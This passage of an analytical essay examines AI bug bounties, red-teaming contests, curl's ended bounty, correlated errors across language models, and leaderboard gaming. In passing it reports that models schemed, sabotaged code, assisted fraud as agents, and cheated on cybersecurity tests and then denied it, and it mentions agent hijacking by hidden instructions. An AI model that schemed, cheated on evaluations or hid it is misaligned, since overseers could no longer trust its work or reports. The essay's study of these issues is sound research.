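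Once a tester has found a flaw, the 40 hours she spent searching no longer affect whether reporting it is worthwhile, and a report is worth an average of 0.60 × $7,500 = $4,500. So a bounty too small to make anyone search may still persuade someone who stumbles on a flaw to report it.

She may make more by exploiting the flaw, though. Suppose it saves her $300 on each order from an online shop. She would need 15 orders to make $4,500, so if she expects the shop to notice after three, she would make more by reporting it. But exploiting the flaw, unlike reporting it, can pay even if someone else found it first, provided nobody has fixed it. It also pays the same day, and a trick that works one time in ten is good enough. She might even exploit the flaw for a while and then claim the bounty. Anthropic's rules forbid this, but it can enforce them only if it notices.

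Selling a flaw could pay far more than reporting it. Google offers up to $5,000 for an attack that steals a model, which the forum post describes as extracting its complete and confidential parameters. A rival company would presumably value those parameters at many times that amount. People who report such an attack to Google probably have stronger motives than the $5,000. They may want to stay within the law, get credit for the discovery or prevent harm.

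Providers' own interests help explain how much they pay. In the earlier example, a second finder saved the public $25,000 but the provider only $1,250, so a provider considering only its own costs would pay at most $1,250 to attract one. By contrast, a break-in to its own systems can cost a provider a great deal. OpenAI pays up to $100,000 for an exceptional security flaw, or $172,000 with bonuses, which is at least 13 times its top reward for a safety flaw.

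### What happens when more people look

If only the first reporter gets paid, each new participant makes the prize less attractive to the others. The table assumes that everyone has the same independent 5 percent chance of finding a particular flaw, that all finders are equally likely to be first, and that the prize is $7,500.

| People looking | Chance that somebody finds the flaw | Average reward per person |
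|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $375 |
| 23 | 69% | $226 |
| 50 | 92% | $138 |
| 100 | 99% | $75 |

The tester in the example, who has a 40 percent chance of coming second, is in roughly the same position as someone competing with 22 others. Increasing the number of testers from 50 to 100 raises the chance of discovery by only 7 percentage points but nearly halves what each person can expect to earn. Some would then leave for a newer program. A company that invites a small group keeps the prize worth pursuing but may leave out the person whose method nobody else would have tried.

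People who reliably find errors can come from unexpected professions. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes the Arena, an online platform where people compete for prizes by attacking AI models. The best performer on the original version was a lawyer from Melbourne. When the Arena opened in 2024, clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says the work now takes much more technical skill because the targets are agents rather than chatbots, and that fewer people are able and willing to do it. The company has added beginners' challenges and training certificates to keep people interested.

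Gray Swan's largest contest so far, in the fall of 2026, had $300,000 in prizes for hijacking agents with hidden instructions. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it. Sponsors of a contest know the total cost in advance, however many flaws people find. The contest also runs in a simulated environment, so nobody has to attack a real customer's agent to win. But it rewards people for finding the flaws the organizers thought to include, and it ends on a fixed date.

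### How curl's bounty ended

The experience of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, shows that reports also cost money to read. Its developers estimate that it has perhaps 30 billion installations. The program's bounty began in 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each.

For years, more than 15 percent of the reports described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5 percent, largely because people were submitting problems that an AI model had made up. If each report takes an hour to check, the time the project spent to find each real vulnerability rose from less than 7 hours to more than 20.

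A bounty can encourage bad reports because they cost the sender so little. Suppose an AI model can write a report for $1, and each report has a 1 percent chance of earning $500. The sender makes an average profit of $4 per report. If each report takes the project an hour to check, it spends an average of 100 hours for each vulnerability it confirms.

At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports, after its founder, Daniel Stenberg, had tried several milder remedies. According to LWN, a news site about free software, he asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned those who used it, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them in public worked somewhat. He decided against charging a fee for each report, partly because some people with real findings wouldn't pay it.

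The number of reports fell at first, but *High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of a post by Stenberg, reports that it later doubled again while the share of confirmed vulnerabilities recovered to about 15 or 16 percent. Nearly every report showed signs of AI. In October, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), curl was preparing to fix 22 vulnerabilities in one release. One was of high severity, a rating the project had given only twice since 2021.

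So people kept reporting real flaws to curl, including a serious one, without the prospect of payment. That weakens the case for bounties on software that anyone can download and search with an AI model. But the end of the bounty was not the only change during those months, because AI models also improved, and curl left HackerOne in January and returned in March. It is also unclear whether the money had attracted the bad reports, because other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, saw no comparable rise in bad reports in 2025.

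Better reports have not reduced the work. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) says AI-assisted reports are now typically accurate, though much too wordy, and that the project can't ignore them. When a flaw is real, the project has to fix it, write a warning to users and publish a new release, which is more work than rejecting an invented one. Many reports also describe combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. Later in October about ten reports arrived each day, and Stenberg wrote in his weekly report of October 24, 2026 that he had spent most of that week sorting them.

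curl's developers also tried closing the door for a while. They accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, and in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) they judged that the month had gone fine. That suggests a short break is survivable, although they couldn't count any flaws that attackers used quietly in the meantime.

Larger organizations have responded in different ways. Hale (2026) reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes in July. Google suspended its bounty for open-source software and promised an update in early 2027, but kept its other programs open. Garland (2026) reports in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* that Google considers the vast majority of automated submissions invalid, a much harsher verdict than Stenberg's.

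In November, OpenAI instead more than quadrupled its typical rewards for medium, high and critical security flaws, on average, and added a bonus for high-quality reports. It also has engineers who use its models to reproduce flaws and test fixes, so it can handle more reports than a small team like curl's. But jailbreaks may still be harder to check than software flaws, because two prompts with completely different wording may exploit the same weakness.

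### Do bounties win over people who would exploit flaws?

The published results of these programs are not enough to answer this question, because a payment shows only that somebody reported a flaw. Without the money, she might have reported it anyway, posted it online, sold it or never looked for it. curl's experience suggests that many people report flaws without payment, but it provides no information about those who don't report at all.

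Bounties are most likely to influence someone who has found a flaw by chance and could make a modest profit from it, and are unlikely to influence a group that wants a weapon. A member of such a group might not be eligible anyway, since Anthropic's security bounty excludes people on US sanctions lists and residents of countries under US sanctions.

OpenAI's November increase could test whether higher rewards turn exploiters into reporters. If they do, OpenAI should first learn of a smaller share of its serious flaws through attacks. A rise in reports would not be enough to show this, because higher rewards also attract honest people who would otherwise have worked on something else. OpenAI would have to publish how it learned of each flaw, and the comparison would have to account for changes in the number of active attackers.

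### What testers may publish

The biology bounties have the strictest secrecy conditions. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A winner can't publish her method, which is sensible if the method produces instructions for a biological weapon. But the wording also seems to stop her from announcing that she succeeded. If OpenAI published how many people tried and how many won, the public would have some idea of how strong the safeguards were, and it wouldn't help an attacker much.

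Anthropic's security bounty is less restrictive. The company says it supports a tester's right to publish, but she has to wait for its written confirmation, and the policy sets no deadline for that. Anthropic also tells her to follow HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines. While she waits, she can report similar flaws to other companies, so a slow reply from Anthropic doesn't have to leave their users exposed.

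Such conditions keep a flaw from the public only if the tester would otherwise have disclosed it. If she would have posted a jailbreak right away, the agreement delays the news for everyone, including attackers, and gives the provider time to fix the flaw. But a tester who would publish early mainly to get attention may refuse to sign.

Secrecy also limits who can help with the repair. Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that curl now asks people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. When the project announces fixes, researchers with AI tools immediately search them for mistakes and for similar flaws, and he would rather have that help before the release. Public reporting gives attackers slightly more time to use the flaws, so curl keeps the serious ones private. More than 90 percent of the reports it has received in recent years would fall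 into the public group. AI providers could divide their reports similarly and keep those about biology jailbreaks secret.

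## Whether competition between providers brings errors to light

A bounty works only if the provider wants to hear about the flaw. Its rivals may be keener, because a company can win customers when people learn that another company's model makes mistakes. Several providers could bring more errors to light than one in four ways:

| How an error might come to light | What has to be true |
|---|---|
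| A banned user moves to a rival | The rival accepts her, its model has the same flaw, and the original provider hears what she found |
| Users compare models and notice that they disagree | The models make different mistakes, and somebody finds out which answer is right |
| Providers test each other's models | They have access to them and publish what they find |
| One provider copies another's fix | It learns of the fix, has the same flaw and can repair it in the same way |

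If a restricted user moves to a rival and exposes a flaw there, the first company can copy the fix, but this helps only if its own model has the same flaw. Users can also find errors by comparing the two models' answers, unless both models make the same mistake. So the more alike the models are, the more each company can learn from the other's testers, and the less users can learn by comparing answers.

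### When a banned user moves to a rival

Ladbrokes could follow SBOBet's odds to learn from bettors it had turned away, but an AI provider learns what a banned tester finds more slowly, if at all. In the earlier example with two finders, banning one raised the average wait for a fix from 50 days to 100. Suppose the banned finder continues at the same pace with a rival whose model has the same flaw. If the original provider hears of her discovery at once, the average wait falls back to 50 days. If she has promised the rival 90 days of confidentiality, it falls only to about 80 days (100 − 50e^−0.9). If the rival's model shares only half of the original model's flaws and the same confidentiality period applies, the average is about 90 days.

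Some tests can also be done only on one provider's system. Reid Southen wanted to know whether Midjourney copied protected images, and he couldn't have found out by testing another company's image generator.

A rival provider may not accept a banned tester either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid unauthorized jailbreaking, so a tester who loses one account over it could lose the next for the same reason. A company that advertised that it accepts banned testers would also attract attackers whom other companies had banned. A teacher banned for publishing one company's wrong answers would probably be welcome at another, but might not stay welcome if she published that company's wrong answers too.

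Many customers reach AI models through an intermediary, which passes their requests to the provider they choose. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers through one such service, OpenRouter. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, used it to put legal questions to 15 models. Using one service is convenient, but a researcher who lost her account there would lose access through it to every provider at once. The intermediary has a reason to act on a single provider's complaint, since that provider could cut it off too. But a provider that sees only the intermediary's name may not notice that a tester it banned has come back.

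### What comparing answers can reveal

Suppose Model A gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, and Model B gives the same wrong answer on 6 of those 10. Someone who compares their answers will see a disagreement on only 4 of A's errors. If B instead got 10 percent of questions wrong independently of A, it would be right on about 9 of those 10, and the comparison would expose those 9 errors.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. They consider claims that a model can only accept or reject, so two models that are both wrong about a claim have made the same mistake. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of claims that both get wrong is:

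p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models are each wrong on 10 percent of claims and their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong on 1 percent. A correlation of about 0.56 raises that to 6 percent, as in the example. The second model then exposes 40 percent of the first model's errors (1 − 6/10).

A disagreement between two models doesn't show which one is wrong. If Models A and B each make 4 mistakes on questions the other answered correctly, the user has 8 disagreements to investigate, and A is wrong in only half of them. A history teacher can check a disputed date in a minute, but a customer who gets conflicting advice about a contract may need a lawyer.

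Comparing models can still find mistakes that nobody suspected. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a project that had unknowingly accepted a wrong translation. Its developers found the error when they tried a second model to save money and the two models disagreed. The paper concludes that agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right, while disagreement is strong evidence that something needs checking. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) argues for using a second model mainly because a single model can be confident when it is wrong, which makes it a poor guide to its own mistakes.

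### How often two models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on the smaller leaderboard, where random guessing would give 33 percent. On the larger one, the rate was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent for guessing.

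Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

The 60 percent figure is easy to misread because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. If Model A gets 10 questions wrong, Model B might also get 5 of them wrong and give the same wrong answer as Model A on 3 of those 5, which is 60 percent. Comparing the two models' answers would then expose Model A's other 7 errors.

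Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that allows for the models' accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will often agree simply because both are right. The measure, called CAPA, takes the agreement beyond what independent models would show and divides it by the most that was possible:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

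The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, but CAPA can also be calculated from the models' answers alone. Suppose Models A and B each get 10 of 100 four-option questions wrong and give the same wrong answer on 6. They agree on those 6 and on the 86 that both get right, or 92 in total. Equally accurate but independent models would agree on about 81.3 percent. CAPA is therefore (0.92 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.57, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

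Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly with question difficulty, so the tendency of strong models to fail mainly on hard questions probably explains little of this trend.

Both studies used multiple-choice tests and models that are now old. Newer work has mostly found similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. Leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. A leading model and an open-weight model, which anyone can download, had a correlation of only 0.07. The next table applies correlations like these to two models that each get 10 of 100 two-option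 questions wrong.

| Pair of models | Correlation between errors | Errors exposed out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 9.0 |
| Leading and open-weight (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.07 | 8.4 |
| Open-weight, different families (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.26 | 6.7 |
| Open-weight, same family (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.36 | 5.8 |
| Leading, different providers (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.42 | 5.2 |

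Switching to a model from another family may help even less than the table suggests. Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlations of 0.26 and 0.36 by reading the models' internal states. With that method, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8 percent of false claims, and two from different families both accepted 8.9 percent. With a second way of reading the internal states, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent for pairs from the same family. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, largely because some models are much more accurate than others. A second model's accuracy therefore matters at least as much as who made it.

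Different models find somewhat different problems. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model in separate sessions shared 52 to 62 percent of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37 to 46 percent. Some of that gap could be because the models found different numbers of problems.

All of these measurements also depend on the answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a science question to which all four models answered D, while the key listed B. The models may have shared a misconception, or the key may be wrong.

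### Comparing many models

With 15 models, a user can find most errors but has to do a lot of checking. Manrique and colleagues tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. Every model was right on 95 and every model was wrong on 5, which leaves 205 that some got right and others got wrong. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed about 29. For at least 24 of these, another model answered correctly, so comparing all 15 could expose most of the best model's mistakes. But the user would have to look into about 205 disagreements, or eight or nine for each mistake exposed.

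Taking a vote is quicker, but the majority answer was right only 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for Gemini alone. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, so that option often won the vote. Not all of the five questions that every model got wrong reveal model flaws. One depended on a document the models didn't have, one was ambiguous, and another concerned a disputed point of doctrine.

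Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of models contains. The formula divides the number of models, k, by 1 + (k − 1)φ, where φ is the average correlation between their errors. For nine models with an average correlation of 0.391, it gives 9/4.13, or about 2.2 independent votes.

All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of the 51 they all gave the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the error. The questions asked whether one sentence follows from another, and the answer counted as correct was the most common one among 100 people, so some of these errors may be defensible minority opinions.

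Even a large number of models can all fail on the same problem. Chen found that all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, compared with only 2.3 percent predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Switching between the models would not have given a user the right answer to any of those 17 problems, though the user could still have told that something was wrong if the models' answers differed.

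Users can catch some shared mistakes by also asking the opposite question. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and a user can notice this without knowing any arithmetic. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found that this check caught between 30 and 78 percent of the false claims that two models both accepted. It missed the rest because the models also rejected the true opposite, so their answers were consistent but wrong.

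If a provider replaces a banned tester with an AI model that checks another model's answers, the checker may miss errors that both models make. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overestimate the accuracy of weaker models because they approve wrong answers that they would have given too. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be 71 percent correct and a Llama model 67 percent correct. On a multiple-choice test with an answer key, the Llama model scored 51 percent and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent. A human tester also has blind spots, but is less likely to share the model's.

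### When providers test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) found several weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4:

- On questions designed to provoke false answers, they refused to answer as much as 70 percent of the time. When they did answer, their accuracy was still low.
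- They resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini overall, although in one test they matched o3 once OpenAI had allowed for mistakes by its automated grader.
- Opus 4 schemed more in OpenAI's tests when it reasoned before answering than when it didn't.

OpenAI found that Anthropic's models were good at keeping secrets and at following a developer's instructions over a user's when the two conflicted. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more willing to help with misuse, including with detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI's o3 behaved best. Neither company found a seriously misaligned model, though Anthropic found that its own models also flattered users too readily.

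The exercise exposed these weaknesses to the public, but how much the companies learned is less clear. OpenAI said that Anthropic's criticisms generally matched what it was already working on, and that its own tests had shown the strength of its reasoning models. OpenAI valued some scenarios it had not prioritized, including tests of whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior". By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5, so users were reading about the previous generation of models.

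The scores are not a fair ranking. For one test, OpenAI took conversations in which people had got its models to disobey a developer and replayed them word for word to Claude. Claude did better, as OpenAI had expected, because the testers had targeted weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Testers who had spent the same time on Claude might have found different weaknesses in it.

A rival has an advantage over a hired auditor because it doesn't depend on the tested company for income. Both companies have been expanding their work with outside evaluators, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about those evaluators' independence. But a rival gains little by publicizing a flaw that its own model shares, because journalists would soon try the same test on both. It may also go easy on a company that is about to test it in return.

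A provider that tests a competitor's models can also lose its access to them. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that the two companies gave each other special access with relaxed safeguards for the tests, and that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly afterwards in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use. If a company as large as OpenAI can lose access this way, an independent tester's access is even less secure.

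The two companies have also come close to a deal to stress-test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. But a company can publish tests of rival models without one. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working as agents. Their 2025 report covered models from across the industry, including Anthropic's.

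A tester with no product to sell is most useful for finding flaws that all companies' models share, because no company can advertise its own model by exposing them. The AI Security Institute, a government body, checked whether five leading models would cheat on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five did, and that most would not admit it when asked.

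### Leaderboards and how companies game them

A leaderboard lets the public compare models without testing them all. On Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. Someone banned by a provider could still question its model this way, though she couldn't choose which models answered.

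The votes show which answers people prefer, and people often prefer a wrong answer that sounds good. In Manrique and colleagues' study of Colombian law, models whose written answers addressed the question more directly tended to be less correct (a rank correlation of −0.46 across the 15 models). A voter who doesn't know the law could easily choose the less correct answer. If both answers contain the same mistake, voting for one of them doesn't expose it.

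Companies also have a strong incentive to look good. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that Chatbot Arena let a few favored providers, mainly Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they chose. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of votes against its rival.

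Part of such a gain can be luck. Suppose a company submits ten identical copies of a model, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 15 points too high. The researchers confirmed on the real site that submitting several identical models can produce a gain.

The missing results matter more for exposing errors than the inflated score. If nine versions did badly, voters saw something wrong with the answers, but only the company learned the scores. The paper, as quoted in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), also found that the site showed closed models to voters more often than open ones and removed fewer of them. The makers of closed models could therefore collect more data and tune their models to the leaderboard. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) notes that Chatbot Arena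 disputes the extent of these problems.

Fleisig and colleagues found that outsiders could also distort a leaderboard's rankings, even if its operators were fair. Using more than 100,000 real votes on 55 models, they simulated people who voted dishonestly, chose prompts that favored one model or entered extra models to hurt its competitors. Each method could lift a model by up to 15 or 20 places, and combining them could lift one by 45. Moving up two or three places required less than 2 percent of the votes. The simulations don't show that anyone has done this, but a company that can raise its ranking this way has less need to fix what voters dislike.

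Leaderboards expose more errors when they publish individual answers as well as scores. Kim et al. and Goel et al. could measure shared mistakes only because their leaderboards had released each model's answer to each question. Anyone reading those files can see exactly what a model got wrong, even if its average score is high. However, a company can still decline to take part or train its model on similar questions.

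### Copying another company's fix

An AI company that fixes a flaw in its model doesn't have to tell anyone, and its competitors may not know about the flaw. If it does announce the flaw, attackers can try to exploit it in the models of every company that hasn't fixed it yet.

Testers who find a flaw in one company's model could warn other companies, but the rules may prevent them. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement for its biology bounties covers all findings, so a winner apparently couldn't warn Anthropic that the same method works on Claude. A better agreement would let her tell other affected companies in confidence. The information would still reach few people, and the companies could all fix the flaw before she published.

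Even a company that knows about a fix may have good reasons not to copy it. Claude models avoided many false answers by refusing difficult questions, but OpenAI noted that the refusals also made them less useful. Suppose a model answers 100 hard questions and gets 60 wrong. If it refused 70 of them at random, it would give only 18 wrong answers, but its right answers would fall from 40 to 12. Companies could reasonably disagree about whether to accept that trade.

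Providers can copy a competitor's restrictions more easily than its fixes, because they can read its usage policy but can't see how it trained its model. If one provider bans a kind of testing and gets no bad publicity, the others have a reason to do the same. If they all do, testers are left with no provider that allows it. Customers are unlikely to switch companies over such a ban, because most never read the policies.

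### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model can't ban anyone who has downloaded it. A tester can ask the model millions of questions, publish whatever she likes and examine its inner workings. Gorbett and colleagues trained a program to look for shared mistakes in models' internal states, which outsiders can't examine in a closed model. Given two claims that a pair of models had both accepted, one correct and one mistaken, the program could pick out the mistake 82 percent of the time on familiar kinds of claim and about 65 percent of the time on new ones. Guessing would score 50 percent.

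Testing open models helps users of closed ones only if the two have similar flaws. The correlation of 0.07 in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* suggests that they often don't. But the open models in that comparison were generally less accurate than the leading models, and the colombian-law results suggest that similarity depends more on accuracy than on whether a model is open. In those results, the open-weight GLM 5.2 answered much like the best closed models, and Claude Opus's answers were closer to Gemini's than to the other Claude model's. The best open models are therefore probably the most useful stand-ins for closed ones, at least for factual mistakes.

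Jailbreaks are harder to predict. Some methods work on models from several companies, including simple, public techniques that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe. But success against an open model doesn't prove that a method would work on a closed one, because companies train their models differently and a closed model usually has filters that check requests and answers. OpenAI and Anthropic had to relax some of these filters to test each other's models properly. An open model running on a user's own computer has only the safeguards its developer trained into it, unless the user adds more.

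A tester can use an open model to develop an idea without risking her account, but she needs the closed model to find out whether the idea works there. Open models also give her no way to test a company's filters, its shopping agent or the tools it has connected to its chatbot, so a ban prevents her from testing those at all.
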